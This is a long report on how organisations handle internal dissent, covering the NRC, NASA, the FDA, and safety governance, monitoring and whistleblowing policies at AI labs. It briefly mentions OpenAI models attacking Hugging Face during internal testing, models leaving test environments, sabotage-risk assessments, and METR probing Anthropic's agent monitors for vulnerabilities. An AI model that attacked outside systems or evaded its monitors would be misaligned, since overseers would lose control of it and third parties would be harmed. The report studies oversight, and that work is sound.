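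The evidence on what happened to employees who used these procedures is poor. In 2010 the inspector general found that several employees' performance ratings had dropped soon after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the reason. The study's staff asked other offices for figures and learned of what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years. Nobody kept a central count, and more than one office could have counted the same complaint. The study suggested that employees may not report reprisal because they expect that nobody will believe them or act, or that they will face more retaliation.

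The NRC also surveyed people who had used the procedures, then blacked out the results to protect their anonymity. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the agency, obtained an uncensored page. It showed that every DPO filer who answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence. The page gave percentages but not the number of respondents. There were probably at least two, because more than one filer told Lochbaum they had answered this way.

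Lochbaum concluded that the NRC clearly had a "chilled work environment", but the study found the data inconclusive. Lochbaum has a point under the agency's own definition, which requires only that several people perceive a risk of reprisal, but almost any large organization would meet it. A firmer conclusion is that a procedure can exist for decades, with written protection against reprisal, while a third of staff still think that using it damages careers.

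The study also found that the agency had no specific process for investigating reprisal against people who raised safety concerns. The agency had written one by 2023, and the DPO directive now refers employees to it.

### New pressure on the NRC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations. That October, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended handling differing professional opinions (DPOs) faster, adding ways to settle them without escalation, and scaling responses to an issue's importance for safety. The alliance supports new nuclear technology, so it has an interest in a quicker regulator, but faster decisions would also help objectors. If responses are scaled, managers might call an issue minor to justify doing less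 about it, so someone other than the decision-maker should judge how serious it is.

By September 2026 the overhaul covered 27 sets of new rules. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the agency for every non-concurrence and DPO about the changes, along with management's responses, within 15 days. Outsiders could not request such records if staff had raised their objections only in conversation. Managers might write refusals more carefully if they know Congress may read them, but staff who don't want to become part of a political fight might be less willing to object.

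### Formal dissent at NASA

After the loss of Columbia, NASA wrote rules for what it now calls formal dissent. A member of a project team who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway, or can dissent if the issue seems important enough for higher management to review. The dissenter and the decision-maker then write down together which facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and what each recommends. Managers at the next level up decide, with engineering and safety officials who don't depend on the project for their funding. A dissenter who loses can keep appealing, as far as NASA's administrator. The decision becomes part of the project's record.

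The joint document is the best part of this procedure. Columbia's managers heard a short oral summary that left out most of the engineers' doubts. Those doubts would have been hard to leave out if the engineers had needed to agree to the wording. NASA can also move much faster than the NRC because it does not need to set up a panel.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted that foam might damage the shuttle, but argued that the crew could then shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on the record but did not try to stop the launch, because they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery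 flew in July and returned safely.

Both men were senior officials whose job included saying no, so the case is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would have fared. But Griffin's answer was good because it addressed the danger they had raised and gave a reason they could check.

A more recent dispute concerned the heat shield of Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts on NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon. An uncrewed Orion returned from the Artemis I flight in December 2022 with charred material broken away from its shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. It decided to fly the crewed Artemis II mission with the same type of shield but change the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that less gas would build up.

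Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. He had left the agency, so he could not use its formal procedure. In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, invited Camarda and other outside experts to review the data with NASA's engineers, and let reporters attend. Isaacman left the meeting confident in the shield. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had raised concerns, thought NASA understood the problem, but Camarda was not persuaded.

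Artemis II's crew came home safely in April 2026, but this does not show that Camarda was wrong, since a heat shield with a 1 in 20 chance of failing would still protect the crew 19 times out of 20. The meeting did let Camarda see NASA's evidence, and it tested NASA's reasoning against a determined critic. A lab would have good reasons to keep reporters out of such a meeting, but it could still let a critic on its staff see the data and question the people who disagree with them.

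### A disputed drug at the FDA

The FDA decides which medicines can go on sale in the United States. A federal regulation requires the file behind each decision to show any significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Staff who worked on a matter can add a memo to the file with their own views. If a scientific dispute continues, they can take it through the managers of their center, the division that handles drugs or devices, and then appeal to an agency-wide board. The board mainly examines whether the center handled the dispute properly, and advises the FDA's commissioner.

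In 2016 the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. The drug seemed to raise the level of a muscle protein that these patients lack, but only by about 0.3 per cent of the normal amount. The agency's reviewers thought this too little to suggest a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, disagreed and decided to approve it.

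Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed the drug, appealed. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board and shared Unger's doubts about the evidence. The commissioner, Robert Califf, nevertheless deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved the drug that September on condition that the maker ran another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA also published the memos in which its officials had argued with each other.

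Unger lost, but doctors and patients could read why a senior FDA official thought the drug did not work. They could also see that the disagreement was partly about values, because Woodcock gave more weight to the needs of patients with no other treatment. The appeal itself was weaker, because Califf, who made the final decision, deferred to Woodcock, whose decision Unger was disputing. An appeal decided that way gives the objector another hearing without much independent judgement of the dispute.

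### Do objections change decisions?

Scolese, O'Connor, Camarda and Unger all failed to change the decision they opposed, but objectors sometimes win at least part of the argument. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns a nuclear plant in Washington state that had mishandled radioactive waste shipments. An objector thought NRC inspectors had accepted the plant's own review of the problem too easily. The panel agreed on one point, writing that it "could not understand the rationale" for finding part of that review appropriate.

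Famous cases probably make the procedures look less effective than they are. If an NRC manager accepts an objection during the informal stage, the objector withdraws it, and the agency does not post withdrawn cases even on its internal website, so the quickest successes are the least visible. A non-concurrence can also improve a draft before anyone outside the agency sees it. The 2018 study examined reprisal and did not assess the procedures themselves, so it doesn't show how often objections succeed.

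Critics worry that such procedures absorb dissent, because the objector spends months filling in forms while the decision goes ahead, and managers can then say they have considered the matter. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch thought that something like this happened to Guido Strack at the EU's publications office. Research on fairness has long found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a proper chance to state their case. A lab might welcome that effect, but it also makes people more willing to accept decisions they were right to oppose.

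A refusal that gives reasons can still be useful. A manager who has to write one may notice a gap in the argument. The objector may learn of a safeguard, and can then stop worrying or look for flaws in it. If something goes wrong later, investigators can see which assumption failed. Griffin's answer about the space station had most of these benefits.

A lab that reviews a sample of old objections each year could also check whether the replies addressed them. If most replies did, objections might rarely succeed just because most of them were mistaken.

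### What 100 objections would cost

Suppose again that a lab's staff file 100 objections, of which 5 are right. A full review by a panel costs $50,000 in staff time. The panel upholds 80 per cent of the correct objections and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones.

The lab could instead have one expert spend a day or so screening each objection, at a cost of $2,000. The expert sends 90 per cent of the correct objections and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones to a panel. The average results would be:

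| | Full review of all 100 | Screening first |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that go to a panel | 100 | 23.5 |
| Cost of reviewing | $5 million | About $1.4 million |
| Correct objections upheld | 4 | 3.6 |
| Mistaken objections upheld | 9.5 | 1.9 |

Full review by a panel costs about $3.6 million more than screening objections first and catches 0.4 more correct objections, or roughly $9 million for each extra one. That is too much to pay to catch a minor fault in a chatbot, but well worth it if missing the objection would lead to $1 billion of damage. The lab should therefore screen ordinary objections and send every objection about a severe danger straight to a panel.

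When a panel reviews every objection, more than two-thirds of the ones it upholds are mistaken, because mistaken objections far outnumber correct ones. This is a fair argument for letting a decision-maker reject the panel's advice, as long as they have to explain why.

These figures leave out delay, which could cost far more. If each of the 100 objections delayed a launch by a week, at $10 million a week, the delays would cost $1 billion, 200 times as much as the reviews. Most reviews should therefore run while work continues. But if a launch could cause severe and irreversible harm, the lab should wait for the review's result before launching.

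### What a lab could copy

None of these agencies has a procedure that a lab should adopt whole. The NRC's is too slow, NASA's has no independent panel, and the FDA's board looks mainly at process. A lab could combine their better features:

- Anyone who works on a model, including contractors, can object in writing before or after a decision, and gets paid time to do it.
- The objector and the decision-maker write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they differ and what evidence would change their minds.
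- Someone with no stake in the release date judges how serious the danger would be if the objection were right. That sets the deadline, which might be two days before an imminent launch and a few weeks for a long-term plan.
- For serious objections, the objector and the decision-maker each name one reviewer and someone independent of both chooses the chair. The reviewers see the underlying data.
- The decision-maker answers the objection itself, in writing, and explains any departure from the reviewers' advice.
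- The objector can appeal to someone who did not make the decision, with the board as the last resort. The person hearing the appeal judges the technical argument as well as the process.
- The lab's record and published totals include the objections it settles informally.
- The lab checks objectors' later careers for signs of retaliation, as it should for anyone who raises a serious concern.

A small lab could run this procedure with a few trained reviewers and a short form. Its hardest problem would be finding reviewers who understand the model but did not help build it, and it might need to bring in outside experts under confidentiality agreements.

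No leading AI lab appears to have published a procedure with all these parts, although OpenAI has a separate route for AI safety concerns.

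## Staff whose job is to object, and the power to stop work

A dispute procedure does nothing until somebody objects. An organization can ensure that somebody does by making it part of a person's job. This critic needs less courage than a volunteer, because nobody expects them to agree. Colleagues may take their objections less seriously for the same reason.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, people make a business decision or a forecast. Some receive only an expert's recommendation, while others also receive a critique of its assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people did better with the critique. Giving them a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, a technique called dialectical inquiry, had no clear advantage.

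Criticism can reduce goodwill within a group. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups of business students made better recommendations when they used a devil's advocate or a structured debate between opposing plans than when they sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. A director who judges a launch meeting by how well everyone got on might therefore drop a devil's advocate who was helping.

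Schwenk compared having a critic with having none. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned critics with sincere ones. Small groups discussed a personal-injury case, and one person in each group argued for a position the others rejected. In some groups this person sincerely held the position. In the rest, the experimenters had openly asked the person to play devil's advocate. Some of these groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's own view. People who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than people who had faced any kind of devil's advocate.

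Even a devil's advocate who believed the assigned position did worse than a dissenter without the role, so a lab can't solve the problem just by giving the job to someone who sincerely objects. Listeners may take a sincere dissenter's willingness to risk the group's disapproval as a sign that the argument deserves thought. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

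An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, and one who sincerely disagrees seems better still. But these results come from short laboratory tasks, and nobody knows how far they apply to specialists who argue with the same colleagues every week.

The role can also make a sincere critic ineffective. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalating the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson White House, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as their in-house devil's advocate. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the opposing case, while the escalation continued.

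Assigned critics can persuade colleagues more easily when their job is to produce evidence. A red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, doesn't have to seem sincere if they can show colleagues a record of the model leaving its test environment. Labs should probably spend more on people who run such tests than on people who argue the other side in meetings.

But a lab with a good red team still needs to listen to everyone else, because a red team mostly tests for the dangers in its remit. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg's worry about procedures applies here too, since the lab may hear only the criticism it has commissioned. When an engineer on another team notices a different danger, the engineer may assume the safety team has already raised it, or a manager may ask why the safety team hasn't.

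### Who pays the critic

The Columbia accident investigators found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the shuttle program they were supposed to check. They recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan, the authority would have had to approve flying with a tank that shed foam.

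NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and soon reorganized it. The agency now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, funded separately from the projects they oversee. A project can't waive a requirement without the agreement of the technical authority responsible for it. If a decision leaves a risk to human safety, the technical authorities have to agree to it, the project manager has to formally accept the risk, and the people exposed to it, or their representative, have to consent.

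This is much stronger than a right to be heard, but it is not an absolute veto. A project manager can proceed at their own risk while a dispute goes up the hierarchy, as long as the next level knows. NASA's administrator can overrule everyone, as Michael Griffin did before Discovery's launch in 2006. The chain of engineering authority also includes the directors of NASA's field centers, who want projects to bring work to their centers. An engineer who is independent of a project's budget can therefore still have a boss who wants the project to succeed.

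A lab can put pressure on a critic through hiring, promotion and the power to abolish their post, as well as through pay. A safety lead whose salary comes from a protected budget may still stop raising objections if the head of research writes their performance review.

Paying staff in shares also gives reviewers at AI labs a financial reason not to recommend a delay. If a reviewer has $2 million in shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost them $20,000. That probably matters less to them than their standing with the director, but a lab could remove the conflict by paying its most important reviewers in cash.

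### The power to stop

An objector with the power to stop work can act before persuading anyone. After a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010, US regulators required offshore oil companies to let any worker stop a job that posed an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Others have to stop at once, and only a designated person can restart the work.

Company rules already gave workers on the Deepwater Horizon the power to stop work. Hours before the blowout, people on the rig were puzzled by the results of a pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. Fear may have played a part, since a survey that spring had found that some of the crew worried about reprisals for reporting problems. But it is also hard to use a power to stop work over imminent danger when nobody is sure the danger exists.

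Toyota's car factories make stopping work less drastic. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix it in time. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. Both plants had the cord, so the difference probably came from how managers had reacted to earlier pulls.

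Evidence from hospitals suggests that junior staff will stop a senior colleague if the rule is clear. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Sean Berenholtz, Peter Pronovost and colleagues gave intensive-care nurses a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 insertions. Bloodstream infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days in early 1998 to none in late 2002. The unit made other changes in those years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the nurses' authority.

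The evidence on pauses in surgery is more mixed. The World Health Organization's 2008 checklist has teams stop before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after they introduced the checklist. But deaths hardly changed after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. Part of the reason may be that teams often skip the pauses or don't fully take part in them. In nearly 300 operations observed in British hospitals, teams paused before the first cut about 87 per cent of the time but before the patient left only about 9 per cent of the time. In roughly a quarter of the pauses before the cut, some of the team did not actively take part. A junior nurse can't easily use a pause to object if the surgeon isn't paying attention.

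A lab could write a similar rule for its models. It might let anyone on the monitoring team pause an internal deployment for 48 hours if, for example, the logs stop recording what the model does. When a pause costs $500,000 and the incident would cost $100 million, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the incident. Close to that threshold, about 199 of every 200 pauses would prevent nothing, and staff would still have to believe that nobody would punish them for those pauses.

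### Who can say no at OpenAI

Companies' published policies often don't make clear who can block a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and no other company scored above 25. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so some may have better arrangements than their documents show.

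OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that reviews evidence of severe risks and recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can make it without the group's involvement. Even if an employee convinces the whole group, leadership can still reject its recommendation.

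OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, it can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints it as a board committee.

The committee's members are part-time directors who, like the non-executives at the Countess of Chester Hospital, depend on executives for information. Its clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to know that monitoring was weak and order the company to fix it.

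### Who can say no at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it.

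Both have to approve, so the officer appears to have a veto, but the policy doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can remove them. Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, have held the post. A co-founder is hard to intimidate but also has a large stake in the company's success.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders with no shares in Anthropic. Under the design the company published in 2023, existing trustees choose new ones, and the trust can eventually elect a majority of the board. It usually learns of a risk decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But Anthropic must get approval from both the trust and the board if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring extra approval here is sensible,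 since almost any lab in a race could make that argument. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

Anthropic has also published some of its internal critics' work. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had set up a team in 2024 to find ways the company's alignment methods could fail, so this kind of criticism was already his job. Signing a public review makes it harder for managers to ignore the reviewer, though it may also make the reviewer more careful about what they write.

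Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model may well catch errors in an argument, but the assessment is partly supposed to establish whether the model can be trusted.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework relied on internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, both led by executives. When a model reached a capability level that could enable severe harm, an "appropriate" governance body had to judge its safety case adequate before deployment. The framework did not specify which council would decide in a given case or who appointed its members.

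| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Nothing | The chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Releases | The same board |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Development and deployment, apparently | Unclear, but the board and the trust receive the officer's decisions |
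| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Risk reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | Nobody in management, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers |
| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Unclear | Nothing | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive their comments |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Unclear | Deployment of models with dangerous capabilities | Company management |

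A body that can block a decision also needs grounds to block it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

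Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version of Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, the change weakened the position of internal critics. Someone who thought the safeguards were inadequate could once argue that the policy required a pause. Now they mostly have to argue that a pause would be wise, so what might have been a report of misconduct becomes a disagreement about safety.

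### When a lab dissolves its critics

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share.

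In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026 it disbanded the team, moved the handful of members to other jobs and made Achiam chief futurist. OpenAI described this as routine reorganization. It also disbanded its Preparedness team that August.

A lab can have good reasons to break up a safety team. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems earlier and have more influence than a separate group that objects at the end. The Mission Alignment team was also small and did more explaining than testing, so disbanding it probably did little to reduce scrutiny of models.

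When a lab dissolves a risk-review team and moves its specialists into product groups, they usually get a boss with a product to ship. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know who now writes the specialists' performance reviews, who controls their computing budget, and whether anyone inherited the team's right to see test results. A board could require executives to answer these questions before dissolving any group that reviews severe risks. Executives could still close teams, but they could not get rid of an inconvenient one without explaining the decision.

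### Auditors who report to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a critic whom executives would find harder to remove. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company manages its risks properly. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. At a lab, the engineers who build a model would be responsible for its risks, the safety team would advise and challenge them, and the auditors would check whether the safety team's challenges worked.

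The auditors could find out how many of the safety team's objections got an answer last year, or whether the summary that reached the board left out a disagreement. They would not have to decide whether a model is dangerous. Schuett suggests they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers and would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks.

He concedes that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest for AI labs, because few people know both auditing and machine learning. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for involving internal audit in their frameworks, even though many large companies in other industries have internal audit teams.

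### Outside assessors inside the lab

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a lab with much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

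That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The lab could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the lab would publish what it planned to do about them. If a manager stopped an employee's warning, assessors could help by checking the logs themselves and reporting what they found under their own names.

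In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

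Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that METR has only about 35 employees and has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. METR refuses money from the labs but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges traces some of its funding to investors in Anthropic. Unlike a bank under government supervision, Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

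These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, and Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors makes it easy to mistake METR for one. But these reasons don't show that METR's findings are wrong or that it is lenient with Anthropic, and its published reviews are some evidence that it isn't lenient.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

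In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested another of the company's judgements that October. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

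An Anthropic employee with doubts about the monitoring could cite this review to a manager, which is more useful than a colleague's private agreement. The review also separates its conclusion from the reasons for it. If the risk is low only because the models can't do much harm yet, the same safeguards may not be enough for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The review fell under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

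METR had much more access for its next assessments, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

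Even assessors with good access depend on the lab to make checkable claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An assessor can establish that a monitor missed 10 of 100 test attacks, but may have no agreed standard for judging whether that is good enough.

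The greater access also came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. Anthropic's policy promises the full risk reports to at least 200 employees, so some of the people best placed to notice a mistake in METR's conclusions work at Anthropic.

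## What AI labs' reporting policies provide

When a lab employee who is not an auditor or red-teamer notices a danger and a manager doesn't address it, what the employee can do next depends on the lab's reporting policy, which states who can raise a concern, with whom, and how they are protected. Most lab employees are in this position. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have made only fragments of theirs public, so most of what outsiders know about those policies comes from the companies' own answers to surveys.

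### Two routes at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, last revised on 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company (OpenAI, 2026). It defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. An engineer who believes that a test was too weak for the model would be raising an AI Safety Concern, while one who believes that a colleague deliberately falsified the test record would be reporting misconduct.

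The first engineer can go to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives the case to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome with an appropriate manager. The engineer gets an update within 30 days unless circumstances are unusual. If the complaint was about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may check in with the engineer again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

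OpenAI encourages the second engineer to start with ordinary discussion, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. The engineer can also escalate at any time to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. They check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may end the review if they conclude that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement", or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

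OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The policy's deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct, so the second engineer could wait longer than the first for a reply. Compliance promises to tell the engineer when the review ends but does not promise to explain the result.

Limiting the review in this way makes sense because compliance staff usually can't judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can find out what the decision-makers knew. Reviewers who asked this on the eve of the Challenger launch would have learned that the officials giving final approval had not heard about the engineers' objections.

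The review would do less for someone like the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring. Compliance could find that senior people had read the warning and made a decision, then close the review without anyone judging whether the monitoring was good enough. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly Compliance interprets "sufficient information", since executives who had never looked at what the monitoring recorded arguably didn't have it.

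OpenAI warns staff that not every safety concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, since people can disagree in good faith. It asks anyone who loses an argument to consider whether the decision-makers meant well, reasoned soundly and allowed a meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is fair, because many objections are mistaken and a company has to be able to settle arguments. But an engineer who hears only that a review is over can't tell whether the reasoning was sound. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has to give its objectors written reasons.

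### Where a broken safety promise goes

OpenAI's policy gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety framework, as its first example of an AI safety concern. But its definition of misconduct covers violations of AI policies only if they are "intentional". If a team carelessly skipped a required test, a report about it would apparently go to the informal review, which has no deadline and no investigator. This is odd, because an investigator could determine whether the team ran the test. The person reporting it also seldom knows whether a colleague skipped the test on purpose.

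In California, breaking a published framework may also violate SB 53, which would make the breach misconduct. An engineer shouldn't have to decide whether it does before choosing a reporting channel. OpenAI could solve this problem by investigating every alleged breach of the framework.

OpenAI's policy also expects managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. If they all did, far fewer warnings would be lost before reaching senior leaders, but the policy includes no way to check whether they do.

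OpenAI's policy lets staff go to any government authority without telling the company first, and protects them from retaliation if they act in good faith. It points them to the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". It lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and only an appendix for the European Union explains that the law sometimes protects people who go to the press. In a summary published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that revealing trade secrets is still forbidden except in legally protected disclosures, partly because the technology matters to US national security.

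### An outside review of OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's new policy is 13 pages long, up from three in 2024. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is hard to know how much they influenced the result.

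At OpenAI, Compliance now coordinates the reporting process. Transformer had criticized the company's 2024 policy for running reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. AIWI considers the change a partial fix, because OpenAI has not explained how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives.

AIWI also found no way to appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with an outcome, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The policy leaves out some SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates to people who report anonymously and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on unwritten practices.

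The policy may also not be legally binding. Most US technology companies can dismiss staff at will, and AIWI points out that a promise in an internal policy usually creates no enforceable right unless the company says it does. Where no statute applies, employees may therefore be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

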